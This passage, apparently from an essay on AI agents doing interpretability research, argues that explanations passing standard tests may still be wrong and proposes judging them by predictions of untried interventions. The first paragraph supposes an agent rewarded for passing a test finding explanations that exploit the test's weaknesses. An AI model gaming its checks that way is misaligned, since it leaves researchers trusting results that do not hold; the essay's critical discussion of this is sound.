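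Agents make it easier to propose an explanation and run a standard test, but they help less with the problem that wrong explanations can pass such tests. Méloux and colleagues used automatic search to find tens of thousands of acceptable interpretations of one tiny network, so a larger search may only produce more candidates. An agent rewarded for passing a test may also find explanations that exploit the test's weaknesses.

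Agents have made neural networks easier to explain if their explanations predict the results of interventions that neither they nor their supervisors have tried, and if those predictions improve as researchers spend more on computing. If the extra spending produces more plausible descriptions but no better predictions, human labour was not the main obstacle.
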